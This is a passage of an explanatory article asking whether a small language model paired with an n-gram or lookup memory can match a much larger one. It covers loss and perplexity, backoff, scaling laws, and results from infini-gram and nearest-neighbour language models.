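# Can a Small Language Model with an N-gram Memory Match a Much Larger One?

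## N-grams, neural language models and what it means to match a larger model

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", after which a decent model assigns a high probability to "blue" or "clear" and a very low one to "refrigerator". The oldest language models are tables, made by counting which words follow which in a large body of text, the corpus, and turning the counts into probabilities. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Their output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, anywhere from millions to more than a trillion, which a training procedure sets automatically. Networks with more parameters predict better but cost more to train and run.

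An n-gram table ten times bigger takes up more memory but needs almost no extra computation, since each prediction looks up only a few entries. This gives a practical reason to ask how much of a large network's advantage is plain knowledge of which words follow which. If most of it is, a small network with a big table could do the large network's work for much less money.

### Measuring prediction

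Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, each a whole word or a piece of one. Rare words are split into smaller pieces, so the vocabulary can represent any text. To train a network, a program compares the network's probabilities at each position in the corpus with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

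The standard measure of success is the loss. Take the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, take minus its logarithm, and average over all the tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that put probability 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Here is an invented model on the four-token text "the cat sat down":

| Correct token | Probability | In nats | In bits |
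|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| cat | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| sat | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| down | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |

The loss is the average of the third column, 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, so the model does as well on average as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens each time. Bits per byte is the total number of bits, 8, divided by the length of the text in bytes. "The cat sat down" has 16 characters, including spaces, at one byte each, which gives 0.5 bits per byte.

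Bits per byte is useful because models have different vocabularies. Suppose a second model splits the same text into eight shorter tokens and gives the whole text the same probability. Its loss per token is 0.69 nats and its perplexity is 2, both half the first model's, although it predicted the text no better. Its bits per byte is still 0.5. Jurafsky and Martin therefore allow comparisons of perplexity only between models with identical vocabularies.

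All of these numbers should be measured on held-out text, which the developers kept out of training. A model can score very well on its training text just by reproducing it, and a table that stores the statistics of that text is especially prone to this.

### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens: a bigram has two, a trigram three. An n-gram model predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last n − 1 tokens in the corpus. Take a corpus of four sentences, with the full stop as a token of its own:

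- the cat drank the milk .
- the dog drank the water .
- the cat chased the dog .
- a dog chased the cat .

"The" occurs seven times, and "cat" follows it three times, so a bigram model gives "cat" a probability of 3/7 after "the". A trigram model uses two tokens of context. "Drank the" occurs twice, once before "milk" and once before "water".

| Next token | Bigram model, after "the" | Trigram model, after "drank the" |
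|---|---|---|
| cat | 3/7 | 0 |
| dog | 2/7 | 0 |
| milk | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| water | 1/7 | 1/2 |

The extra token rules out the animals, and longer context also helps on real text. Jurafsky and Martin trained n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 with word frequencies alone, 170 with bigrams and 109 with trigrams. In nats per word, that is 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69, so the first word of context lowers the loss by 1.73 nats and the second by only 0.44.

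"The dog chased the cat" is a good sentence, and the corpus contains every word in it, but not the trigram "the dog chased". The trigram model therefore gives "chased" a probability of zero after "the dog". Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so one unseen trigram makes the loss of the whole text infinite. A bigger corpus reduces the problem but does not remove it. Shakespeare's works run to 884,647 tokens with a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million different bigrams and 7 × 10^17 different four-token sequences. Nearly all of these are missing from the works. When a long history does occur, few different tokens follow it. Only six ever follow "It cannot be", for example, and a four-gram model of Shakespeare ends up reproducing lines from *King John*.

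The usual cure is to fall back on less context when the longer context fails. One simple version, which Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, called stupid backoff, gives each candidate token w a score after a history h, the tokens just before it:

- If w follows h somewhere in the corpus, the score is count(h, w)/count(h).
- Otherwise the score is 0.4 times the score of w after a shorter history, h without its oldest token.
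- With no history left, the score is the plain frequency of w in the corpus.

For "chased" after "the dog", the trigram count is zero, so the rule drops "the" and uses the counts for "dog" alone. "Dog" occurs three times, once followed by "chased", so the score is 0.4 × 1/3, or 0.13. For "water" after "the cat", the bigram count is zero as well, so the rule uses the frequency of "water", 1 token in 24, and multiplies it by 0.4 twice. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/24, or about 0.007. The scores after a given history can add up to more than 1 (after "the dog", "drank" and the full stop score 1/2 each, and "chased" adds 0.13), so they must be rescaled before they can be used to compute a loss. The rule is crude but still in use. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) adopts it with the same factor of 0.4.

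The method goes back to 1913, when Andrei Markov used it to predict vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. From the 1970s, speech recognition systems at IBM and elsewhere relied on it. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from 1956 that such models, however useful to engineers, could not be a complete account of human grammatical knowledge.

### What a transformer does differently

A transformer, the network design behind most large language models, replaces counts with arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each token has a learned vector, its embedding, and training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar surroundings. A count table stores "the kitten" and "the cat" as separate entries, so it has no count to use for "the kitten" if the corpus lacks that phrase. A network processes both with the same parameters, so if the vector for "kitten" lies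 near the vector for "cat", what it learned about cats carries over to kittens. A transformer can also use text from much further back, because its attention operation combines information from all earlier positions, up to a limit of a thousand tokens or many more, with weights that depend on the text itself. If a story introduces Marta in its first line and "she gave the letter back to" comes three hundred tokens later, a trigram model has only "back to" to predict from, while attention can bring in the name. A larger n would let an n-gram table use more context, but the number of possible entries grows exponentially with n, and the table would still need identical words to apply anything from old text to new text.

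### The advantage of size as a number

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their losses. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, this scaling law reads:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. No network can achieve a lower loss, however large it is. A/N^α is the amount by which the loss of a perfectly trained network with N parameters exceeds E. B/D^β is the further loss that comes from training on only D tokens for a limited number of steps. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates determined by the exponents α and β.

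The constants first published were off, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered much of the data from a published plot and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.97 nats for a network of 100 million parameters and 2.53 for one of a billion, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Only the size term differs between them, at 0.80 nats for the smaller network and 0.36 for the larger.

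The larger network's loss is thus 0.44 nats lower, which means that it gives the correct token about 1.55 times as much probability on (geometric) average, and perplexity falls from 19.5 to 12.6. Training the smaller network on more text would close some of the gap without any table. Training computation grows roughly as N times D, so the computation used to train the larger network could instead train the smaller one on ten times as much text. The formula then predicts a loss of 2.77 for the smaller network.

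A table's gain can't all be treated as a substitute for model size if its n-grams come from a corpus much larger than the D tokens the network trained on. The table then adds data as well as storage, so part of its gain belongs to the formula's last term, for data, instead of the middle term, for model size. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly note that systems that retrieve passages from a text store in effect increase the amount of training text.

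The formula is still the most popular of its kind, but it is reliable mainly within the range of sizes that people have trained. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed artificial data on which two sets of constants both came within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the training range, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differ about 75-fold. An estimate of the network size that a table is equivalent to has the same weakness when it exceeds the largest network in the comparison.

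### Stating the question

The question is whether a hybrid model, made by attaching an n-gram-like component to a network called the backbone, matches a plain model several times larger than the backbone. A plain model is the same kind of network trained without the component. Both "n-gram-like" and "match" have several meanings, and the answer can easily change depending on which meanings are used.

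The component is some form of lookup memory, a store that the system consults by a key and that can grow with almost no added computation per token. It may be any of these:

- A count table holds n-gram frequencies from a corpus, like the toy example but with billions of entries. Training does not touch it.
- An n-gram embedding table holds vectors that training adjusts along with the network, and the last few tokens determine which rows to read. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million bigrams, too many for a row each, so designers usually compute the row number with a hash: treat the token numbers as digits of one big number, divide by the number of rows and keep the remainder. Unrelated n-grams then sometimes share a row.
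- Retrieval searches a store of passages for ones similar to the current text and makes use of what came next in them. The resemblance need not be word for word, which makes this the least n-gram-like of the candidates.

Where the memory connects to the network also matters. Output mixing takes a weighted average of the network's and the table's next-token probabilities. If the network gives "milk" a probability of 0.2 and the table gives it 0.5, a mix with a quarter of the weight on the table gives 0.275. Input injection feeds what the memory returns into the network as vectors, and the network can learn when to use or ignore them.

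Most comparisons define a match as equal loss, because loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly. But loss is an average, so two models with equal loss can predict individual tokens differently. A model that gives the correct token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at two positions has the same loss as one that gives 0.3 and 0.3. If the answer to a question appears at the second position, the two models are not interchangeable. A stricter standard is equal scores on tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems. Jurafsky and Martin note that lower perplexity usually goes with better task performance but does not guarantee it. Right-or-wrong marks are noisy for small models, so Magnusson and colleagues rely mainly on the bits per byte of the correct answers. The strictest standard would be equal behaviour, with the same strengths and errors on the same texts, and equal loss is far from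 enough to establish that.

Whether a small model matches a larger one also depends on whether the comparison holds total parameters or computation equal. In an ordinary network, the two rise together. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, pointed out that they can vary separately in a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. Lookup memories separate them further. A backbone of 100 million parameters with a table of 900 million has a billion parameters in total but needs roughly as much computation as a 100-million-parameter network. Holding total parameters equal means comparing it with a plain model of a billion parameters, while holding computation equal means comparing it with one of little more than 100 million, which is much easier to match.

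To compare hybrids, *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) defines a hybrid's equivalent size as the number of parameters a plain model needs to reach the same loss, and its multiplier as the equivalent size divided by the size of its backbone. Finding the equivalent size involves training plain models of several sizes, plotting their losses against size on a logarithmic axis, joining neighbouring points with straight lines, and finding the size at which these lines reach the hybrid's loss. Clark and colleagues had earlier derived a similar measure, the "Effective Parameter Count", for mixtures of experts.

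With the constants above, a table that takes 0.1 nats off the loss of the 100-million-parameter network makes it equivalent to a plain model of 147 million parameters, a multiplier of 1.47. The same 0.1 nats off the billion-parameter network gives a multiplier of 2.57, because the curve is flatter there and a plain model has to grow much more for the same improvement. A table's gain in nats can therefore shrink as backbones grow while its multiplier holds steady. Table parameters can also be less effective than network parameters even when the multiplier is above 1. If the table in the smaller hybrid has 100 million parameters, each of them stands in for 0.47 of a backbone parameter, and a plain model of 200 million would beat the hybrid. To match the billion-parameter network with a 100-million-parameter backbone, the table would need a multiplier of 10, which means closing the full 0.44-nat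 gap between the two networks.

Researchers hold three broad views on whether a small language model with an n-gram memory can match a much larger one. The first is that extra size mostly helps a model memorise statistics, which a table can store more efficiently. The second is that extra size lets a model do more computation over the context, which no table of n-grams can perform. The third is that lookup and computation do different jobs, and a table that stores fixed phrases leaves the network more capacity for everything else.

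They differ on four questions. How many network parameters does a table of a given size replace, and does that number hold as the backbone grows? Does the gain come from the corpus statistics in the table, or would any added parameters produce the same gain? How much of the gain depends on overlap, where held-out text repeats the training corpus or the memory word for word? And does a lower loss also improve results on tasks that require knowledge and reasoning?

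## The view that size mostly buys memorised statistics

In any large body of text, a few words and phrases appear constantly and a great many appear rarely. The phrase "of the" appears millions of times in a network's training data, but the name of a village doctor or the wording of a local by-law may appear only twice. Researchers call these rare items the long tail.

According to the first view, large networks owe most of their advantage to remembering rare names, phrases and facts. A small network already handles grammar and common phrases well, so the extra parameters of a large one go mainly into storing these rarer items. Networks store them poorly, whereas a table can record a phrase the first time it appears, using only a few bytes.

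### How well networks learn rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on trivia questions depends on the number of training documents that cover the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

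Human raters who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had had many documents and was poor both times on the rest.

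Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. On questions with fewer than a hundred relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Extending that line to human accuracy gives a model with more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The extrapolation is too long to serve as a forecast, but the slope suggests that adding parameters is a very inefficient way to improve accuracy on rare facts. Supplying text from outside the network was much more efficient. When the prompt included three Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search, the GPT-Neo models, with at most 20 billion parameters, no longer did badly on the rare questions. The network still had to process those paragraphs, so this is evidence for keeping facts outside the network, but not for n-gram counts in particular.

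BLOOM dates from 2022, and today's models know far more. But in their review of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) find persistent failures on rare, specialised and culturally specific knowledge, even though scaling has improved average performance.

Part of the reason is that a network keeps little from a single exposure. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to help write 120 passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted these into the training text of OLMo, an open model, using versions with one and seven billion parameters, and tracked the log probability the model gave to phrases from the passages. It jumped within a few dozen training steps of each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text.

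In the seven-billion-parameter network, midway through training and after ten exposures to the same passage, every tenfold increase in the number of steps erased about a quarter of the gain. The fitted line reaches zero after about 10^11 further tokens, and in other settings after somewhere between 7 × 10^10 and 10^12. If a fact appears less often than that, the gain from each exposure fades before the next one, and the network never learns the fact however long it trains. Chang and colleagues call this interval the learnability threshold. They warn that its true value may differ from their fitted one and probably varies from fact to fact.

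The larger network gained more from each exposure, and its fitted line took longer to reach zero (perhaps partly because the smaller one trained at a higher learning rate, which means bigger adjustments at each step). More training did not increase the gain per exposure. These results fit the first view rather well, since they mean a bigger network is better at storing rare items. A count table doesn't forget at all, so once it has recorded that "leadership" followed "under Zorgon's", the count stays at 1 however much other text it processes. But the table holds only the exact words, whereas after an exposure the network also gave more probability to the right phrase at the end of a paraphrased sentence.

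### The "cognitive core"

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a similar division of labour in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He argued that people are poor at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns. Language models can recite long passages of their training text, and he suspects that this recall distracts them. He would like to remove the memory and keep what he calls the cognitive core, a model that retains "the algorithms for thought" and looks up the rest.

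Karpathy guesses that a billion parameters could be enough for a very good core. In twenty years, he thinks, one could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. He argues that current models are large because they have to compress all of their internet training text, most of which is rubbish. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," he told Patel. He had earlier put the size at a few billion parameters (*andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*).

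This is a prominent researcher's hunch, with no experiment behind it. Karpathy expects the small core to come from cleaner training data and from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. He does not suggest, as the n-gram proposal does, that word statistics could replace the model's memorised knowledge. He would also keep some knowledge in the core, because a model that had to look everything up could not reason internally.

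In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that knowledge and intelligence can be separated so neatly. He says that a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would in practice be rather dumb, and he gives young people as an example. If he is right, a small network that gets its missing facts token by token from a table may still be worse at using them than a larger network.

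### Output mixing and why it favours rare items

The simplest way to attach a memory to a network is output mixing, the weighted average of their next-token probabilities:

p = λ·p_memory + (1 − λ)·p_network

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually choose it by testing values on held-out text. Suppose λ is 0.3. One token to predict is the second half of a rare surname, which has a low probability under the network but is stored in the memory. Another is an ordinary word that the network predicts fairly well but that never followed its context in the memory's corpus.

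| Correct token | Network | Memory | Mixture | Network's loss | Mixture's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of a rare surname | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.284 | 3.91 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary word | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.05 |

The loss on the surname falls by 2.65 nats, while the loss on the ordinary word rises by only 0.36. However wrong the memory is, the mixture keeps at least 70% of the network's probability, so the loss on any token cannot rise by more than −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. The possible fall has no such limit, because the network's probability for a rare name can be arbitrarily small. If every token resembled one of these two, the memory would lower the average loss as long as it had the answer for at least 12% of them.

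So a memory that is wrong most of the time can still lower the average loss, and it helps most on rare items, where the network's own probabilities are lowest. The mixture also fixes the n-gram model's worst defect, an infinite loss when a count is zero, because the network always adds some probability.

A fixed weight is inefficient, though. The mixture loses 0.36 nats on every token to which the memory gives no probability, and it gives the memory only 30% of the weight even when the memory is almost certainly right. A system that could tell these cases apart in advance would do better.

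### Early hybrids

People combined n-grams with neural networks long before transformers. In 2011, Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues did this for speech recognition in *Strategies for Training Large Scale Neural Network Language Models*. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a summary of the text so far in a layer of artificial neurons. To the network they added a separate weight for each combination of a next word with the one or two words before it. They used a hash to fit these weights into an array of fixed size, and trained them together with the network. Only two contexts are active at any position, so the array adds about as much computation as two extra neurons.

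This small hybrid matched larger networks. On held-out broadcast news, a plain network with 80 neurons had a perplexity of 183. Adding an array of a billion weights lowered that to 123, while a plain network needed 480 neurons to reach 125. Speech recognition error rates were also similar, with a 40-neuron hybrid getting 12.42% of words wrong and a 320-neuron plain network 12.38%.

The array was enormous next to these networks, however. With a vocabulary of 84,000 words, a network of this design has roughly 168,000 weights per neuron, nearly all of them in its input and output layers. This makes it possible to compare total sizes:

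| Weights in the array | Perplexity of the 80-neuron hybrid | Nearest plain network | Total weights, hybrid | Total weights, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 160 | 160 neurons (160) | 23 million | 27 million |
| 100 million | 136 | 320 neurons (138) | 113 million | 54 million |
| 1 billion | 123 | 480 neurons (125) | 1,013 million | 81 million |

The first ten million weights were an efficient addition even by total size. After that, the hybrid needed steadily more weights relative to the plain network it matched, and at a billion it needed more than twelve times as many. It still needed far less computation, which was what Mikolov and colleagues wanted. They estimate that the design cut training from weeks to days.

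Simply averaging the 80-neuron network's probabilities with those of a conventional count-based four-gram model worked nearly as well, giving a perplexity of 127. Using both methods at once lowered it to 113.

In *NN-grams*, Damavandi, Kumar and colleagues at Google (2016) used input injection instead. Their network received the last nine words, plus counts of how often the candidate word and its recent context had occurred together in a corpus of 26 billion words. On Italian dictation, it got 8.2% of words wrong, against 8.8% for a six-gram model. With only the counts as input it got 8.5% wrong, and with only the words 8.8%, so the counts were the more useful input. On short spoken search queries, the network barely improved on the six-gram model (14.8% against 14.9%). Damavandi and colleagues compared it only with n-gram models, not with a larger plain network, so their results don't show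 how much larger a plain network would need to be to do as well without the counts.

Bakhtin, Szlam and colleagues (2018), in *Lightweight Adaptive Mixture of Neural and N-gram Language Models*, went back to output mixing and dealt with the fixed weight. They trained a tiny extra network, with at most 2,572 parameters, to choose λ afresh for each word from a few clues, such as how sure each model is of its prediction and how far the n-gram model had to back off. On a benchmark of about a billion words of news, the results were:

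| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Five-gram model alone | 66.96 |
| Neural network alone | 33.01 |
| Mixture with a fixed weight | 29.80 |
| Mixture with a weight chosen per word | 28.70 |

The five-gram model has twice the network's perplexity, but mixing its predictions with the network's still lowers the network's loss by 0.10 nats with a fixed weight and 0.14 with a variable one. Bakhtin and colleagues looked at the places where the five-gram model beat the network by a wide margin. Most involved long proper names, such as "Senator George H. Winner", and others were phrases that matched the training text exactly. They describe both as essentially memorisation tasks. The network was far better than the n-gram model on rare words in general, but mixing the two also helped most on those words. Mixing can help even where the n-gram model is usually worse, because a few large gains can outweigh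 many small penalties.

### Infini-gram: the longest match in trillions of tokens

These experiments used small networks and mostly short n-grams. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) repeated the idea with networks of up to 70 billion parameters and an n-gram model with no fixed n. At each position, the n-gram model finds the longest run of tokens, ending at the current one, that occurs in its corpus. It then gives each possible next token a probability equal to the share of those occurrences that the token followed.

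The toy corpus about cats and dogs contains "the cat drank the milk" and "the dog drank the water". The context "a dog drank the" never occurs in it, but "dog drank the" occurs once, before "water", so "water" gets a probability of 1. A trigram model would use only "drank the" and divide the probability equally between "water" and "milk". Because the rule uses the same context for every candidate token, the probabilities add up to 1 without rescaling, unlike the scores from stupid backoff. But every token that never followed the matched context gets a probability of zero, so the model needs to be mixed with a network.

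No one could store all the counts this requires. A table of five-token sequences alone takes 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and longer sequences are even more numerous. Liu and colleagues instead keep the corpus itself and a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there (strictly, in order of the token numbers). The places where "drank the" begins are next to each other in this list, just as words that begin with "dra" are in a dictionary. A program finds the first and last of these entries by repeatedly halving the list, about forty times for a trillion tokens. The number of entries from the first to the last is the count. To count "drank the water", the program searches again within that stretch.

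The corpus and the array together take 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens, and both can stay on disk. Counting a sequence takes about 20 milliseconds, whether it has two tokens or a thousand. Computing a full set of next-token probabilities from the longest match takes up to 180 milliseconds. This computation needs no graphics processor, but it would be slow for a chatbot.

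Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on the Pile, a large collection of mixed English text. The memory held 360 billion tokens from the Pile's training portion, excluding documents that shared most of their 13-token sequences with the test text. Predictions from the longest match gave the correct next token more than half of the probability at 47% of positions, compared with 29% for a five-gram model built from the same text.

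The length of the match and the number of continuations help show in advance which of the n-gram model's predictions to trust. When at least 15 tokens matched, the model was right more than 75% of the time. It was also right about 75% of the time when only one token had ever followed the matched context, which was the case at more than half of all positions. Liu and colleagues call these single-continuation predictions sparse. Even where Llama-2, a family of neural networks that Meta released in 2023, gave the correct token a very low probability, sparse predictions were right up to half of the time. When mixing the n-gram and neural predictions, Liu and colleagues therefore used one weight for sparse predictions and another for the rest.

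The model is good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names. Given "educated at Tr", it completes "Trinity College". It is much worse at producing the first token of a name, which is a problem for the long-tail argument. After the first token, the model can complete "Trinity College" from which tokens usually follow which. Predicting the first token requires information about where this particular person studied, and the sentence leading up to it may not appear word for word in the corpus. However, Liu and colleagues found evidence that their model can beat the largest Llama-2 on LAMA, a test of short factual statements, so the weakness may depend on how the text words the fact.

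Their test perplexities for the plain networks and the hybrids are below. For Llama-2, they added a second corpus, RedPajama (1.4 trillion tokens), to the memory.

| Network | Parameters | Alone | With the Pile as memory | With the Pile and RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 22.86 | 13.58 | |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 16.69 | 11.18 | |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 15.40 | 10.33 | |
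| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 14.08 | 10.79 | |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 7.77 | 6.76 | |
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 4.66 |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 5.43 | 4.76 | 4.42 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 3.95 |

Llama-2 has its own vocabulary, so its perplexities are not comparable with the others.

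The smallest GPT-2 hybrid scores 13.58, which beats the 14.61 of the plain 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, a network nearly 14 times its size. Most of this gain probably comes from the data. GPT-2 did not train on the Pile, and the memory gives it access to 360 billion tokens of the same kind of text as the test. GPT-Neo did train on the Pile, and its smallest version beats the largest GPT-2 without any memory, scoring 14.08.

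GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were also trained on the Pile, are therefore a fairer test of whether a table can replace size. With the memory, the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo reaches a perplexity of 10.79, still much worse than the 8.61 of the plain model ten times its size. By Kocur's interpolation method, it is equivalent to a plain model of about 440 million parameters. The memory does make up for a smaller difference in size, since the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the memory (7.36) beats the plain 2.7-billion-parameter model (7.77).

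With both corpora in the memory, Llama-2 13B scores 4.42 and beats the plain 70B network, which scores 4.65. The 7B hybrid roughly matches the 70B network at 4.66. With only the Pile in the memory, neither hybrid matches the 70B network. Meta has not said exactly what text Llama-2 trained on, so it is again hard to know how much of the gain comes from extra data.

The same table allows a more direct check on the first view, because most of the gap between small and large networks remains when both are given the memory. If size mostly provided the statistics that this memory holds, most of the gap should have disappeared. The plain 70B network's loss is 0.226 nats lower than the plain 7B network's, and with the larger memory attached to both, the gap is still 0.165 nats, or 73% of what it was. The share that remains is 70% between the smallest and largest GPT-2, and 79% between the smallest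 GPT-Neo and GPT-J. So the memory provides only part of what size does, and a small hybrid that catches up with a large plain network does so largely by gaining something that the large network also lacks. Output mixing with two fixed weights is a crude way to use a memory, though, and a better method might replace more of what size provides.

The gains grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of the memory's size. Nearly all of them came from the part of the memory that held the same type of text as the test (encyclopedia articles for encyclopedia articles, for example), so it is unclear how much they depend on outright repetition. Liu and colleagues caution that the mixture may not help a model write text and may even make its writing worse.

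### Nearest neighbours: looking up similar contexts

Exact matching breaks down as soon as the wording changes. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", which call for nearly the same next words although they have only "Dickens" in common. Their nearest-neighbour language model treats such contexts as similar. It works as follows:

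1. Run a trained network over a corpus. At every position, save the vector that the network computes for the context, together with the token that came next. The collection of these pairs is the datastore.
2. To make a prediction, compute the vector for the current context and find the 1,024 saved vectors at the smallest distance from it.
3. Give each of these neighbours a weight of exp(−d), where d is its distance. Add up the weights for each next token and divide by the total.
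4. Mix the result with the network's own prediction.

Suppose there are three neighbours. Two of them, at distances of 1 and 3, were followed by "milk", and the third, at a distance of 2, was followed by "water". Their weights are 0.37, 0.05 and 0.14, so "milk" gets a probability of 0.76 and "water" gets 0.24.

Khandelwal and colleagues first built the datastore from the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia used to train their 247-million-parameter network. Adding it lowered perplexity on held-out articles from 18.65 to 16.12, or by 0.15 nats. This is good evidence for the first view, because the datastore contained no new text. The network had trained on all of it repeatedly and still failed to retain a good deal of useful information. The improvement came mainly from names, facts and near-copies of training sentences.

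A network can memorise the long tail of its training text. *Generalization through Memorization* trained another copy of its network without dropout, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. This copy learned to predict every token of its training text perfectly, but its perplexity on held-out text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the normal network. Mixing its predictions with the normal network's lowered perplexity by only 0.1, whereas adding the datastore lowered it by 1.9. A network of this size evidently has room for the long tail, but memorising it makes predictions worse elsewhere, and a datastore avoids that problem.

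Their best-known experiment tested whether a datastore could replace more training. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and training the same design on about 3 billion tokens lowered this to 15.17. Keeping the first network unchanged and putting the 3 billion tokens in its datastore lowered perplexity further, to 13.73, so looking the text up worked better than training on it. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the network trained on 3 billion. However, all of these networks had 247 million parameters, so the experiment shows that lookup can replace training text, but not whether it can replace size.

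The search also does more than an n-gram model, because its keys come from the network. One test passage is about a New Zealand rugby team's tour and ends with "a significant impact on the". Many passages in the datastore contain "impact on the", followed by "game", "district" or another word. The search put 99.8% of its probability on "development", the correct word, because one stored passage was about the same tour. A table keyed on only the last three words could not have singled out that passage. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in an ordinary n-gram model instead, perplexity improved by only 0.2 points.

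That last figure seems inconsistent with the large gains from infini-gram. The most likely explanation is scale, since infini-gram searches thousands of times as much text and can use matches of any length. Liu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of memory directly, using a network of 1.3 billion parameters trained only on permissively licensed text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia was 20.02. Nearest neighbours had lowered this to 14.5 in earlier work, and the longest match lowered it to 11.84. But the nearest-neighbour datastores held at most 1.2 billion tokens, against 360 billion for infini-gram, so the comparison reflects how much text each method can practically search more than which kind of key is better. Even after compression, the keys of Khandelwal and colleagues take 64 bytes per token, about nine times what infini-gram uses to store the token and its place in the suffix array.

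Like the nearest-neighbour design, Infini-gram uses a store that needs no training, leaves the network unaltered, and combines their predictions in a weighted average. It replaces the vectors with exact matches. *The COUNT*, by Magnusson and colleagues, keeps the corpus counts but returns to backoff for contexts that never occur. Recent n-gram embedding tables derive instead from the hashed weights that Mikolov and colleagues trained along with their network in 2011.

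## The view that size buys computation that n-grams cannot do

When Llama-2 7B and 70B both had the infini-gram memory, 73% of the gap between them remained. According to the second view, this remaining gap is most of what extra size provides. Predicting the next token often requires working something out from the text so far, such as who "she" refers to or what a sum comes to. A network with more parameters can do more of this computation, which a longer list of word sequences cannot replace.

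More training text can't fully substitute for size either. With the scaling-law constants given earlier, a network of 100 million parameters would have a loss of 2.61 nats even after training on unlimited text, while the billion-parameter network reaches 2.53 after only 20 billion tokens. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that a model can be too small ever to reach a larger one's loss, even with infinite data. But the reason could still be that small models lack room to store things, as the first view holds. The case for computation therefore rests on three more specific claims about what a table of n-grams lacks. The prompts below are invented and treat each word as one token.

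### Most long contexts are new

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 different trigrams. A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains about 10^13 trigrams, so even if none repeated, it would include only 1% of the possible ones. For five-token sequences, the share is at most one in a trillion.

Given the prompt "For lunch, the marmoset peeled", a trigram table looks up the pair "marmoset peeled", which may well occur nowhere in the corpus. If so, the table has to back off to "peeled" alone. It would then favour words like "off" or "and", although a reader expects "a" and then some kind of fruit. A network can treat the marmoset like the other fruit-eating animals in its training text.

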